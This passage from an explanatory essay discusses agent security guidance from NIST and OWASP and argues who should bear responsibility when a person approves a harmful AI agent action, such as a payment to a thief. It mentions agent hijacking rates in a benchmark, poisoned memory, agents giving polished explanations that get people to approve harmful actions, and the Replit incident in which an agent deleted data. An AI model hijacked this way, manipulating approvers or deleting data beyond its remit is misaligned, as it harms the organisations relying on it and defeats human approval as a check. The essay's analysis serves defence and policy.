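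The law amending the AI Act does not change the GDPR. The Commission has proposed separate changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that negotiations were continuing.

### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

Professional guidance deals with agents more directly than the law does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary standards and tests. In January 2025, its AI safety institute reported that new attacks hijacked an agent in the AgentDojo benchmark 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing attack. In early 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents and began an initiative to develop agent standards.

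OWASP, a non-profit known for cataloguing software weaknesses, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications, which are built around agents. The risks, summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, include misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of inherited privileges, poisoned memory, and errors that spread from one agent to others. The ninth is human-agent trust exploitation. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) describes confident, polished explanations that led people to approve harmful actions.

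Including this risk in OWASP's list is valuable because security teams then have to test the approval prompt. However, the list only categorises risks and does not measure how common each one is. The choice of category can also point to the wrong remedy. OWASP gives the Replit incident as an example of a rogue agent, which suggests fixing the agent's behaviour, although limiting its access would also have prevented the deletion.

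### Who is responsible for an approved action

Suppose a manager approves a payment to a thief. The approval prompt showed the right supplier, the right amount and an account number, but not that the number had come from a stranger's email the day before. The thief is to blame, but someone still has to bear the loss. The AI Act does not settle who, because it mainly sets duties that regulators enforce. Compensation depends largely on contracts and liability law.

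The case for holding the developer responsible is that it designed the prompt and could have recorded where the number came from. One change by the developer would protect every customer. People often approved unsafe requests in experiments, so careless approval is also foreseeable, and Teichmann reads the AI Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse. However, the developer does not know the firm's suppliers and cannot tell whether a new account is genuine. If it had to pay for every bad approval, it might add even more prompts or block useful work. Several companies may also share the developer's role, since one often builds an agent on another's model. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires written agreements about the information and technical help that model suppliers provide.

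The deploying organisation chose to connect the agent to its bank account and benefits from the time saved. It can limit payments to confirmed accounts, require a second person to approve large sums, and give staff enough time to check payments. The case for holding it responsible is strongest for a large company with security specialists that turned off a protection, and weaker for a small firm that relied on the supplier's defaults and had no way to inspect the agent.

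The user was the last person who could have stopped the payment, and may have information that no software has. If approval carried no responsibility, people would have less reason to read the prompts. A manager who ignored a clear warning, or skipped a telephone call that the firm required, deserves part of the blame. But people cannot judge evidence they never saw, and holding them responsible in such cases would let a developer shift the losses from a bad design to its customers by adding an "Allow" button.

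The fairest rule is that users become responsible for what they approve only if the prompt gave them enough information to recognise the problem and they had the time and authority to refuse. Otherwise, most of the responsibility should lie with whoever could have supplied the missing information or limited the damage at reasonable cost. In this example, that is mainly the developer if its software never recorded where the account number came from, and mainly the firm if it had switched that recording off. Applying the rule requires a record of exactly what the prompt displayed, because a log that records only "approved by user" would make the manager look responsible in every case.
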